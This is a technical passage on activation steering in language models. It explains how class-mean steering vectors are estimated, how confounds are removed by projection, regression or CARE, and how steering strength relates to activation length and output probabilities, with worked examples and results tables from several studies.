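Their experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. They added every vector at layer 13, chose its strength on a validation set and measured the result on separate test questions. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the behaviour.

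| Behaviour | Class mean | PCA on pair differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 79.5 |
| One-box tendency | 65.1 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 55.8 |

("One-box tendency" refers to a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.) For all seven behaviours, subtracting the class-mean vector also lowered the probability the most.

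Im and Li's comparison is good evidence that the class-mean vector works well without rescaling, but weaker evidence that its direction is better than those found by PCA or the classifier. The PCA vectors had length 1, and each classifier vector was as long as one standard deviation of the activations along it. Im and Li tested strengths only from 0.5 to 3, too narrow a range to make up for large differences in length. They note that for corrigibility the classifier found a direction similar to the class-mean direction, and they attribute its smaller effect to the vector's length. Comparing directions alone would require giving all the vectors the same length or searching a much wider range of strengths.

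The results for free replies were less one-sided. GPT-4 rated the replies from 0 to 10, and Im and Li compared the ratings with the vector added and subtracted. The class-mean vector made the larger difference for four behaviours, and the classifier's vector did for the other three: corrigibility (7.58 points, against 2.28 for the class-mean vector), wealth seeking (2.52 against 0.44) and survival instinct (1.46 against 0.89).

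Im and Li then looked only at the test questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the matching answer. Adding the class-mean vector lowered the probability of that answer for every behaviour, by between 6.6 and 53.3 percentage points. The classifier vector raised it for every behaviour, by between 1.4 and 12.4 points. The drop from the class-mean vector is consistent with the theorem, whose objective only involves moving negatives onto positives. Adding the same vector to positives can move them to where the model has no useful behaviour, like the points at (6, 3) and (8, 5) in the example. An average over all test questions can hide this harm, so it helps to report these questions separately from the rest.

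### Belrose's worst-case argument

If researchers knew which direction a model relies on for a property, they would add that direction, but they usually don't know it. In a blog post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Nora Belrose asks which vector is the safest to add in that situation. If β is the unknown direction, the model's internal score for the property is β · h plus a constant. Adding a vector u of length 1 changes this score by β · u.

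The argument rests on three premises:

- The model's score is linear, a weighted sum of the coordinates.
- The score predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant, meaning the same score for every example. The labels may be noisy, and the model's version of the property may differ from the researcher's.
- The measure of prediction error is convex, and it never penalises a higher score on a positive example or a lower score on a negative one. The usual loss functions for classifiers meet this condition.

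It follows that β · v is positive. If it were not, the average score of the positives would be no higher than that of the negatives. Replacing every score with its class average can't increase the expected error, because the error is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, since the positives' score rises or stays the same and the negatives' score falls or stays the same. Every example now has the same score, and the error is no larger than at the start, so the model's score was no better than a constant, which contradicts the premise.

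Belrose also proves the converse, that any direction whose dot product with v is positive can beat a constant after suitable scaling and shifting. The labels therefore rule out half of the possible directions for β and give no further information about it.

If the researcher adds a vector that isn't parallel to v, some β that the labels allow will have a negative dot product with it. In the example, the LDA vector is (4, −1). The labels allow β = (1, 5), because its dot product with v is 3 + 10 = 13, but its dot product with the LDA vector is 4 − 5 = −1. In a model that used this β, adding the LDA vector would lower the score it was supposed to raise. Only the direction of v has a positive dot product with every allowed β, and in this sense it is worst-case optimal.

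The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size. If β is almost perpendicular to v, the effect is close to zero. Another vector might work much better for a particular model's β. The argument also doesn't cover side effects, such as a loss of fluency.

Linearity is the easiest assumption to doubt. The layers after the intervention are nonlinear, so a weighted sum only approximates them, and the approximation gets worse as the added vector gets longer. There is also no single β for a property whose values are arranged in a circle, like the days of the week.

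Belrose's premise about prediction can fail even when v separates the classes well. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed class-mean vectors from the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. In three models and across five concepts, they found vectors that reliably distinguished positive from negative texts but consistently weakened the behaviour when added. At such a head, the score that matters for the behaviour decreases along v, so it isn't the kind of score the premise describes, even though another score computed from the same activations predicts the labels very well. Good separation is evidence that a researcher can read the concept from the activations, but whether adding v strengthens or weakens the behaviour still needs to be tested.

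Finally, the theorem uses the true class means. A researcher has only estimates from a limited number of examples.

### How the error falls with more examples

Suppose that the examples are independent draws from each class. Take a single coordinate whose variance among the positives is s². The average of n₊ positives has variance s²/n₊, and the same reasoning applies to the negatives. Because the two samples are independent, the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two variances. Adding this up over all coordinates gives the expected squared distance between the computed vector and the true one:

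expected squared error = tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here is the total variance over all coordinates.

Suppose the true v has length 10 and the activations have 1,600 coordinates, each with variance 1 in both classes, so both traces are 1,600.

| Examples per class | Expected squared error | Typical length of the error | Approximate cosine similarity with the true v |
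|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | 17.9 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 64 | 8.0 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 32 | 5.7 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.98 |

With ten examples per class, the error in the estimate of v is longer than v. Halving the length of the error takes four times as many examples. The cosine similarities are calculated as if the error were perpendicular to v, which is nearly true of random errors in so many dimensions.

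Most of the error comes from the smaller class. With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, the positives contribute 80 to the expected squared error and the negatives contribute 1.6, so collecting another 1,000 negatives would reduce the total by only 0.8.

The members of a matched pair are not independent, so the error is instead the total variance of the pair differences divided by the number of pairs. If every coordinate has unit variance and a correlation of 0.9 between the two members of a pair, each coordinate of the difference has variance 0.2 instead of 2. A hundred such pairs therefore estimate v as accurately as a thousand unmatched examples per class. Pairing doesn't change v for a given set of examples, but v varies less between sets of matched pairs than between sets of unmatched examples.

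Braun measured how quickly vectors converge in practice as pairs are added, using the smaller Llama 2 chat model and 36 datasets of paired multiple-choice answers. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. Most datasets reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are somewhat inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Comparing vectors from two separate halves of the data gives a similar check without this overlap. Vectors converged faster for behaviours whose pair differences pointed in similar directions. The formula predicts this, because such differences have little variance compared with the length of their mean.

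Before filtering, the persona pipeline has 1,000 responses per side, but they answer only 20 different questions. Responses to the same question resemble each other, so the error is larger than the formula gives for 1,000 independent examples. Writing more questions reduces this error more than sampling more responses to the existing ones, but neither removes a confound.

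## Removing shared or unwanted components

If the researcher has a direction for a confound, such as a vector for text length, they can subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along it. For a direction u of length 1, the residual direction is

r = v − (v·u)u

Here (v·u)u is the component of v along u. With v = (3, 2) from the earlier example and u = (0, 1), v·u is 2, the component is (0, 2), and the residual direction r is (3, 0). The dot product of r with u is always zero, so adding r to an activation doesn't change the activation's projection onto u at that layer.

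For several directions, the formula becomes

r = v − (v·q₁)q₁ − (v·q₂)q₂ − … − (v·qₖ)qₖ

where the q's have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Confound directions rarely are, and subtracting them one after another then gives the wrong result. Suppose v is (3, 2, 1) and the unwanted directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the second scaled to length 1. The first subtraction gives (3, 0, 1). The second gives (3, −0.5, 0.5), which again has a component along the first direction. The remedy is to replace the two directions with perpendicular ones that span the same plane, here (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting both of these leaves (3, 0, 0).

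### What projection costs

Projection shortens the vector. If c is the cosine similarity between v and u, the length of r is √(1 − c²) times the length of v. A similarity of 0.2 leaves 98% of the length, but 0.94 leaves only 34%. Researchers usually scale r back up to compare it with other vectors at the same strength, which also scales up the sampling error. In the earlier example with 100 examples per class, the true v had length 10 and the error had length 5.7. Removing a direction with a similarity of 0.94 reduces the true part to 3.4 but leaves nearly all of the error. The cosine similarity between the computed and true residuals is therefore only about 0.52, compared with 0.87 between the computed and true v.

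The direction u is also an estimate. Suppose the unwanted direction is (0, 1), but the examples used to find it also differ in the wanted property, so the researcher estimates it as (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component along this estimate from (3, 2) leaves (0.96, −0.72). Most of the wanted first coordinate is gone, and the second has changed sign.

r loses Belrose's worst-case guarantee because it isn't parallel to v. If the model relied on β = (−1, 2), adding (3, 2) would raise its score for the property by 1, but adding (3, 0) would lower it by 3. Projection therefore assumes that the model doesn't rely on the removed component.

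### What researchers remove

A confound is easiest to remove when it is labeled, like the topics in the skewed training set of Xenos and colleagues. They projected out the topic direction, and also tested a method that needs only the concept labels and uses the spread of the activations to estimate what to remove. This second method scored 0.543 on the skewed set, close to the 0.583 from projecting out the known topic direction, and its vector was almost perpendicular to that direction.

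Another option is to remove variation found in neutral text. The researcher runs PCA on activations from text unrelated to the property and projects the first few principal components out of the steering vector. This can remove unlabeled differences in format or subject. But ordinary text also varies in sentiment, for example, so this could remove part of a sentiment vector.

When several properties are related, a researcher can remove from each property's vector the components that lie along the others. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, did this for two causes of jealousy: another person's superior result, and how much the field matters to the person who failed. They added a third vector, for Tuesday versus Thursday, as a placebo. They projected each vector off the other two, rescaled it, and used it to steer eight models. Both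 jealousy vectors moved the models' jealousy ratings in the expected direction, and the weekday vector had little effect. The vectors therefore still steered after projection, but finding out whether projection improved them would require the same test with the original vectors.

Overlap also matters when a researcher controls two properties at once. Adding two fixed vectors gives the same sum in either order, but order can matter for methods that set an activation's projection to a chosen value. Starting from (0, 0), setting the projection onto (1, 0) to 5 gives (5, 0). Setting the projection onto (0.6, 0.8) to 0 then gives (3.2, −2.4), which lowers the projection onto (1, 0) from 5 to 3.2. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proves that the order does not matter when the directions are perpendicular.

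Removing directions one at a time can hide how much a vector depends on them. Kocielnik and colleagues took their vectors for risk-taking dispositions and projected out the other families of vectors that change questionnaire answers. Removing one family at a time left an average of 72% of the vectors' effect on the answers, while removing all of them together left 7%.

### Regression on labelled confounds

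Projection needs a direction for the confound. Regression needs a label for the confound on every example, and it can give a different vector.

Suppose short negative texts have the activation (0, 0), the property adds (3, 1), and being long adds (0, 2). If 75% of the positives but only 25% of the negatives are long, the class means differ by (3, 1) plus half of (0, 2), which is (3, 2). Projecting out the length direction gives (3, 0). A linear regression with the property and length as inputs gives (3, 1) for the property, because it compares positives with negatives of the same length.

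Regression gives the property's own direction, including the part that lies along the length direction, so adding it still increases the projection onto length. Projecting out the length direction prevents this but also removes part of the property's direction. If every positive example were long and every negative example short, regression could not separate the property from length, but projection would still work with a length direction computed from other texts.

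Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied this kind of separation to correctness and self-judgement. Correct answers are mostly ones that the model judges to be correct, so a "correctness" direction may represent the model's judgement of its answer. Lu had four chat models answer questions about maths and film actors, eight times per question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu took one of each, asked the model in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct, and kept only confident judgements.

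Lu computed an ordinary class-mean direction from correct and wrong answers in one subject and tested it on answers in the other subject for which the two labels disagree. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected. The probability of this ranking for a random pair was between 0.57 and 0.87. A direction for correctness should give a probability below 0.5.

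To separate correctness from the model's own judgement, Lu calculated the correct-minus-wrong difference separately for answers the model endorsed and answers it rejected, then averaged the two. The same calculation with the labels swapped gave the self-judgement direction. When correctness and the model's judgement conflicted, the self-judgement direction ranked cases by the model's opinion with a probability of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction ranked them by correctness with a probability of only 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

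A possible reason is that regression doesn't make the directions perpendicular. If being long added (0, 20) in the example above, the regression direction would still be (3, 1), but it would give a long negative a score of 20 and a short positive a score of 10. Projecting length out of (3, 1) would correct the ranking. Lu tested the directions only for reading, so the effect of adding either one to the model is still unknown.

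Regression can also remove unwanted components from a reading without changing the vector. Lu regressed each answer's score on its length and average log-probability and kept the residuals. The self-judgement direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all eight tests, so neither length nor average log-probability explains the gap.

### CARE: a shared direction and a residual for each context

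A direction computed in one context, such as short direct requests, often fails in another, such as requests framed as role-play. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, give two possible reasons. The direction may include a feature that goes with the property only in the training data, or the model may represent the property differently in each context. Their method, context-aided representation extraction (CARE), learns one direction that all contexts share and a residual direction for each context. It fits them as parts of a single classifier:

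score = w·h + r_c·h + b

Here w is the shared direction, r_c is the residual for context c, and b is a constant. Both directions have length 1, and every r_c is perpendicular to w. An optional penalty discourages w from working much better in some contexts than in others. On new text, the researcher can use w alone or add r_c if the context is known.

In the main test case, the property is grammatical number. The contexts are simple subjects ("The grandfather") and subjects with a clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were simple and 95% of the plural ones had a clause. Karlekar and colleagues then tested the directions on data where this correlation was the same, absent, or reversed.

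Accuracy is how often the direction gives the right grammatical number. The verb ratio compares the probabilities of the two verb forms after an intervention that replaces the activation's projection onto the direction with the projection from a matching sentence of the other number. A ratio above 1 means that the model still gave a higher probability to the verb that fits the original subject, and a ratio below 1 means that the intervention reversed this. These are the results for layer 10 of GPT-2, averaged over 20 runs.

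| Direction | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 93.3% / 1.68 | 50.0% / 0.72 | 6.0% / 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% / 19.2 | 56.6% / 22.3 | 19.2% / 27.8 |
| CARE, shared only | 99.4% / 7.00 | 90.9% / 8.91 | 84.5% / 11.2 |
| CARE, shared and residual | 99.7% / 1.90 | 92.0% / 2.22 | 85.9% / 3.71 |

A direction that detected only the clause would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The class-mean direction scores very close to this, so it is almost useless for detecting number. A reader could not tell this from the first column alone.

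Yet the class-mean direction had the best verb ratio in the reversed test, 0.31, while CARE's shared direction left the model preferring the original verb by 11 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on the mix of sentences, since the class-mean direction didn't switch the preference when the training correlation held. The test also swapped a projection, which differs from adding a fixed αv. However, Karlekar and colleagues found a similar result for toxicity when they removed the projection and added a fixed amount of the direction. At layer 11 of GPT-2, the class-mean direction identified toxic statements with 54.2% accuracy on an even mix of target groups, compared with 70.2% for CARE's shared direction. But it raised the share of toxic continuations by 77.1 percentage points, compared with 27.0 for CARE's shared direction.

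One of the two CARE versions was the most accurate in 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data. For interventions, CARE was best in 19 combinations and the class mean was best in the other 11.

The residuals sometimes carried the misleading signal themselves. In the reversed test, adding them lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 6.1% on a Ministral model and from 68.5% to 12.8% on Gemma. This is probably because the classifier has one constant b for all contexts. A residual can therefore reduce the training error by pushing every score in its context towards the label that is common there, which helps only while the correlation between context and label holds.

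It is also unclear how much of CARE's advantage comes from knowing the contexts. To test its tolerance for labelling errors, Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped a growing share of the context labels. With half flipped, the labels contain no information about the sentences, but the shared direction still reached 88.0% in the reversed test on GPT-2, up from 83.5% with correct labels. They interpret this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that something else in the training procedure, perhaps the fixed length of the directions, produces much of the gain over logistic regression.

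Karlekar and colleagues test whether the residuals matter by replacing each example's residual with that of another context and measuring how far accuracy falls. In artificial data, accuracy barely changed when only the shared direction carried the property, but it fell sharply when the contexts had conflicting directions.

### When the shared component is part of the property

CARE keeps what the contexts of one property have in common. With several properties, a researcher may instead want to remove what their vectors have in common, so that each vector affects only its own property. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, tried this with emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time.

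Kuli computed class-mean vectors for anger, happiness, surprise and sadness, each relative to neutral speech. The anger, happiness and surprise vectors had nearly the same effect. According to an emotion classifier, the anger vector made the voice sound more happy than angry, and so did the surprise vector. Kuli then scaled the four vectors to length 1 and used PCA, without centring, to find the main direction they share. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.94 with this direction, and the sadness vector only 0.245. Kuli removed some or all of each vector's component along this direction, restored the vector's length and steered the model on 240 sentences. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the intended emotion.

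| Share of the common component kept | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| A quarter | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |

Removing the whole component that anger shares with happiness and surprise left an anger vector with almost no effect, with a probability of anger of 0.016. Kuli describes this as below the rate without steering, but the paper gives 0.001 for unsteered speech, so a small effect may remain. Removing half of the component worked much better. The probability of anger rose to 0.288, and the probability of happiness fell from 0.334 to 0.162. The shared component is apparently part of what makes speech sound angry. It may be arousal, the energy in an excited voice.

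The sadness vector is a useful control. It contained little of the common component, and its effect hardly changed, so rescaling or disturbing a vector doesn't by itself destroy its effect. Steering toward surprise got worse at every step, so the best share to remove for one emotion isn't necessarily the best for another.

Part of the overlap comes from the speakers' voices, which vectors from the same recordings share. When Kuli built the vectors from different speakers, the similarity between emotions fell by roughly a third. Using different speakers for each emotion would not help, since every vector would then contain a difference between speakers. It is better to balance the speakers and estimate the shared direction on separate recordings. The evidence is limited to one model and one automatic classifier, with no human listeners, and half was the best of only four settings on the sentences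 in the table.

### Dividing a vector into a known part and a remainder

The same formula can show how much of a new vector lies along an existing one. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) used ready-made vectors for roles such as a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate to reduce sycophancy. With strengths tuned on separate questions, these three lowered the models' preference for the sycophantic answer 68% as much as a purpose-built CAA vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

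The role vectors might have worked because they contain the sycophancy vector. In an appendix, Kelkar and colleagues therefore split each one:

role vector = (role vector · u)u + remainder

where u is the CAA vector scaled to length 1. The role vectors also have length 1, and their cosine similarities with u are all between −0.17 and 0.17. The part along u is therefore shorter than 0.17 and the remainder longer than 0.98. The two lengths don't add up to 1 because the parts are perpendicular, so it is their squares that do.

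Kelkar and colleagues point out that these are lengths, not shares of the effect, since a short component can have a large influence on later layers. The CAA vector points towards sycophancy. In Gemma, the three role vectors have zero or positive similarity with it, so their parts along u should have no effect or increase sycophancy. The drop in sycophancy must then come mainly from the remainder, unless the two parts interact. In Qwen, the similarities are negative, so both parts could contribute to the drop. Random vectors of the same length also lowered sycophancy in Qwen, on average by about a third to a half as much as the role vectors, so some of the effect there may not depend on the direction.

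The direct test is to add each part separately, first at its length within the full vector and then scaled to the full vector's length. Kelkar and colleagues tested some remainders alone but left these tests out of their main analysis, and the runs on Gemma used only one test split. In those runs, the remainder for a fourth role, a contrarian, had no statistically significant effect.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

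Adding one of two perpendicular vectors to an activation doesn't change its projection onto the other at that layer, but the model's later nonlinear steps can combine their effects. For example, a unit in the next MLP might output x + y − 1.5 when this is positive and zero otherwise. Starting from (0, 0), adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the unit at zero, but adding both makes it output 0.5. Normalisation can also make a change in one direction affect another. Adding (3, 0) to the activation (0, 1) gives (3, 1), and scaling this to length 1 reduces the second coordinate from 1 to 0.32, although the added vector had no component there.

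Kocielnik and colleagues measured this kind of dependence between two families of steering vectors, one from task instructions and one from the models' own choices. They first projected each family out of the other's vectors before steering. Both families kept 92% of their effect, so their directions have little in common. When they instead projected the other family out of the model's activations, at every layer and token, the instruction vectors kept 61% of their effect and the own-choice vectors 40%. Later layers apparently turn steering along one direction into changes along the other, and part of the behaviour depends on those changes.

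Removing directions from activations needs its own controls, because it can also damage abilities the model needs for the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed their twelve surface-feature directions from the activations during the questionnaires, steering almost completely stopped working. Removing twelve random directions had practically no effect, so the number of directions wasn't the cause. But removing the surface-feature directions also changed unsteered models' answers, perhaps because the directions for quantities and response format help a model produce a numerical rating.

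## How the effect changes with steering strength

The coefficient α sets how far to push along the steering direction. Doubling α doubles the added vector but not the effect. A small α may leave the text unchanged, and a very large one can make a model produce the same output whatever the prompt. Comparing strengths across layers, models or papers also requires a common unit, which α alone doesn't provide.

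### Units of strength

Researchers express steering strength as α itself, as the length of αv relative to the activation's length, or as the distance moved along v in standard deviations. Suppose the activations at a layer have length 100, v has length 8 and α is 2. Then αv has length 16, which is 16% of the activation's length. If the projections of ordinary activations onto v's direction have a standard deviation of 4, adding αv moves an activation by 16/4 = 4 standard deviations.

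A raw α chosen for one layer is hard to reuse at another because activations get longer as they pass through a model. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, measured this growth in seven models. In Qwen3 1.7B, the average length rose 192-fold, from 15.7 at the first layer to 3,016 at the last. In Gemma 2 2B, it rose only from 90 to 424. A steering vector of length 10 would be 64% as long as the average activation at Qwen's first layer and 0.3% as long at its last.

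The number format of a model's weights can also affect how large a given steering strength is relative to the activations. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) steers a Qwen model whose weights are compressed to four bits each, and reports activation lengths of about 430 at layer 10, compared with about 50 in uncompressed models. Its strengths of 40 to 60, applied to a vector of length 1, are therefore 9 to 14% of the activation's length. In an uncompressed model, a strength of 7 would be about 14%.

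Stating the strength as a share of the activation's length removes these differences. Xenos and colleagues scale v to length 1 and multiply it by α times the activation's length, so an α of 0.16 adds a vector 16% as long as the activation at every layer and in every model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses the same unit. The unit only suits methods that add a vector. Some other methods rotate the activation or move it part of the way to a target, and their strengths have no direct equivalent in this unit.

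The share also depends on which length it is divided by. Xenos and colleagues use each token's own length, but many researchers use an average, and lengths vary between tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures this variation three-quarters of the way through seven models. For four of them, the table gives the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of the mean.

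| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports similarly small variation for the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, between 1.7% and 8.0% from the fourth layer on. The large figures for all prompt tokens come mostly from the start of the prompt, where the first token's activation can be many times longer than the rest. If the first token's activation has length 5,000 and the other 99 have length 100, the mean is 149, so a push of 16% of the mean length is 24% of the length of each of the other 99. Using the median or leaving out the first token avoids this problem.

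Measuring the push in standard deviations along v shows how unusual the steered activation is for the model. In the example, v has length 8 and the class means are two standard deviations apart, so α = 1 moves an average negative example to the positive mean. With α = 2, the push is twice the distance between the means. Expressing the push as 16% of the activation's length doesn't show this, because most of that length may lie in directions unrelated to the property.

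*Rule vs. Consequence* instead checks each coordinate separately. At the highest steering strength, 94.2% of the coordinates stayed within three standard deviations of their usual mean, which the paper takes as a sign that steered activations stay in the normal range. This check is weak because a large shift spread over many coordinates changes each one very little. If 1,600 independent coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, and v has equal components in all of them, moving four standard deviations along v changes each coordinate by only 0.1.

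### How the added vector reaches the output

The residual stream carries αv to the end of the model, along a route that engineers call a skip connection. The activation after the last layer is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the later attention and MLP parts add. These parts can strengthen the push, weaken it or turn it into changes in other directions.

A normalisation step rescales the activation before each attention or MLP part, and again before the model computes the token probabilities. It usually divides the activation by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a weight learned in training, so the later parts receive the activation's direction but not its length. If the activation grows from length 100 to 400 over the next ten layers and those layers add nothing along v, a push that began at 16% of the activation's length ends at 4%.

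Normalisation also limits what a larger α can do at the steered layer. The table shows the effect of adding vectors of different lengths to an activation of length 100 perpendicular to v. The last column gives the size of the original activation's contribution after normalisation, relative to no steering.

| Length of αv | New length | Change of direction | Original contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
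| 16 | 101 | 9° | 99% |
| 50 | 112 | 27° | 89% |
| 100 | 141 | 45° | 71% |
| 300 | 316 | 72° | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 84° | 10% |

The first 50 units of steering turn the activation by 27°, while the 700 units between 300 and 1,000 turn it by only 13° more. As steering gets stronger, the original activation, which holds the information about the prompt, makes up less of the result. It has hardly changed when the steering vector is 16% of its length, but almost none of it remains when the vector is ten times its length.

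### Angle and length

Adding αv changes an activation's angle to v and also its length. Aparin and Gaintseva separate the two. For a steering vector of length 1, the strength that gives an activation a cosine similarity of γ with v is

α = r (γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

where r is the activation's length and c its cosine similarity with v before steering. To reach a similarity of 0.5, an activation of length 100 needs an α of 58 if it starts perpendicular to v, 37 if it starts at 0.2 and 77 if it starts at −0.2. An activation of length 200 that starts perpendicular needs 115. One fixed α therefore turns some tokens much further than others, even within the same sentence.

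Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether a property is encoded in an activation's direction or its length by training probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (on two datasets) in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Scaling every activation to length 1 changed the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. Probes that received only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. The information about these properties is therefore in the direction. Length could still matter for steering, because changing it could affect how well the model works.

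They tested this by turning every token's activation until it had a chosen similarity with v, then either keeping its original length or making it 20% longer. They measured the target property with a task score, such as the share of positive or non-toxic continuations, and the damage with perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In each table cell, the first number is for the original length and the second is for the longer one.

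| Similarity with v | Change in task score (points) | Perplexity relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6 / +0.8 | 1.10 / 1.12 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 / +6.0 | 1.71 / 1.69 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 / +7.3 | 7.98 / 6.21 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 / +4.8 | 151.8 / 83.5 |

Steering to a similarity of 0.3 gave nearly all of the benefit. Raising the similarity to 0.5 added about one point at most and multiplied the perplexity by about four, and at 0.7 the task score fell as well. The extra length helped most at 0.7, where it almost halved the perplexity, but the model was still unusable, with a perplexity 83 times the normal level.

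Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered property, but they didn't test this. There may be a simpler explanation. Normalisation removes any scaling of the activation, so the next part of the model receives the same input. But lengthening the activation makes everything that later layers add smaller in comparison. If those layers respond badly to a strongly steered input, their errors then have less effect.

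Ordinary addition lengthens the activation. An activation that starts perpendicular to v is 40% longer by the time its cosine similarity to v reaches 0.7. Aparin and Gaintseva found that adding a vector did much less damage than rotating the activation to the same angle without changing its length, but only when they chose a separate α for each token. With one α for all tokens, shrinking the activations back to their original length after the addition made little difference to perplexity. This is hard to reconcile with length mattering much, and the paper doesn't explain it. All of these tests steered at a single depth in each model.

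Two steered activations can have the same length and the same angle to v but differ in how well the model continues the text. In another test, the researchers kept both fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11°. Perplexity rose by a further 22 to 23% on average.

### A simplified model of steering

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of the effect mathematically. A real language model is too complicated for this, so they make several assumptions:

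- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. In their example, the concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters.
- A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
- The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token. It has no further layers and no normalisation.
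- Training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

The steering vector is the class-mean direction, computed from equal numbers of contexts with and without the target concept. Because the model is linear up to the logits, adding αv changes each token's logit by α times a fixed number M:

M(z) = average log-probability of token z after positive contexts − its average after negative contexts

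M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, then gives

steered probability of z = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / (sum of p(y) e^(αM(y)) over all tokens y)

where p(z) is the probability without steering. Steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

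Token probabilities must sum to 1, so a positive M doesn't guarantee that a token's probability keeps rising. The rate of change is the token's current probability times its M minus the average M, where the average is weighted by the current probabilities of all tokens. This average rises with α because tokens with a high M gain probability. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average, peaks when the two are equal, and falls after that. Only tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than those inside it.

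For example, if a researcher steers towards joy, the logits might be 2 for "rain", 1 + α for "glad" and 2α for "joyful", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

| α | "rain" | "glad" | "joyful" | "glad" or "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 | 0.998 |

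The probability of "glad" rises from 0.245 to a peak of 0.333 at α = 1, where the average M is also 1, and then returns to 0.245, although its logit rises throughout. The probability of a joyful word reaches 0.910 at α = 2, so a researcher who tracked only "glad" would wrongly conclude that steering had stopped working there.

The combined probability of the target concept always rises with steering strength α, following an S-shaped curve. Its log-odds, the log of the ratio of the concept's probability to the probability of everything else, grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, which is always positive. If this difference were constant, the curve would be exactly logistic. In the example, the difference increases from 1.27 at α = 0 to 1.73 at α = 2, so the curve is only approximately logistic.

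If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability approaches zero as α becomes very large in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this in words as a return to the unsteered value, but their theorem and its proof give zero.

### The loss near zero and the limit at large strengths

Cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimises, is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. In the simplified model, steering increases it by approximately

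½ α² × (variance of M)

when α is small. The variance is over the next tokens in a given context, averaged across contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the curve is flat. In the example with three tokens, the variance is 0.42. If the unsteered probabilities are correct, the loss rises by about 0.002 at α = 0.1 and by about 0.009 at α = 0.2, so doubling a small strength costs roughly four times as much.

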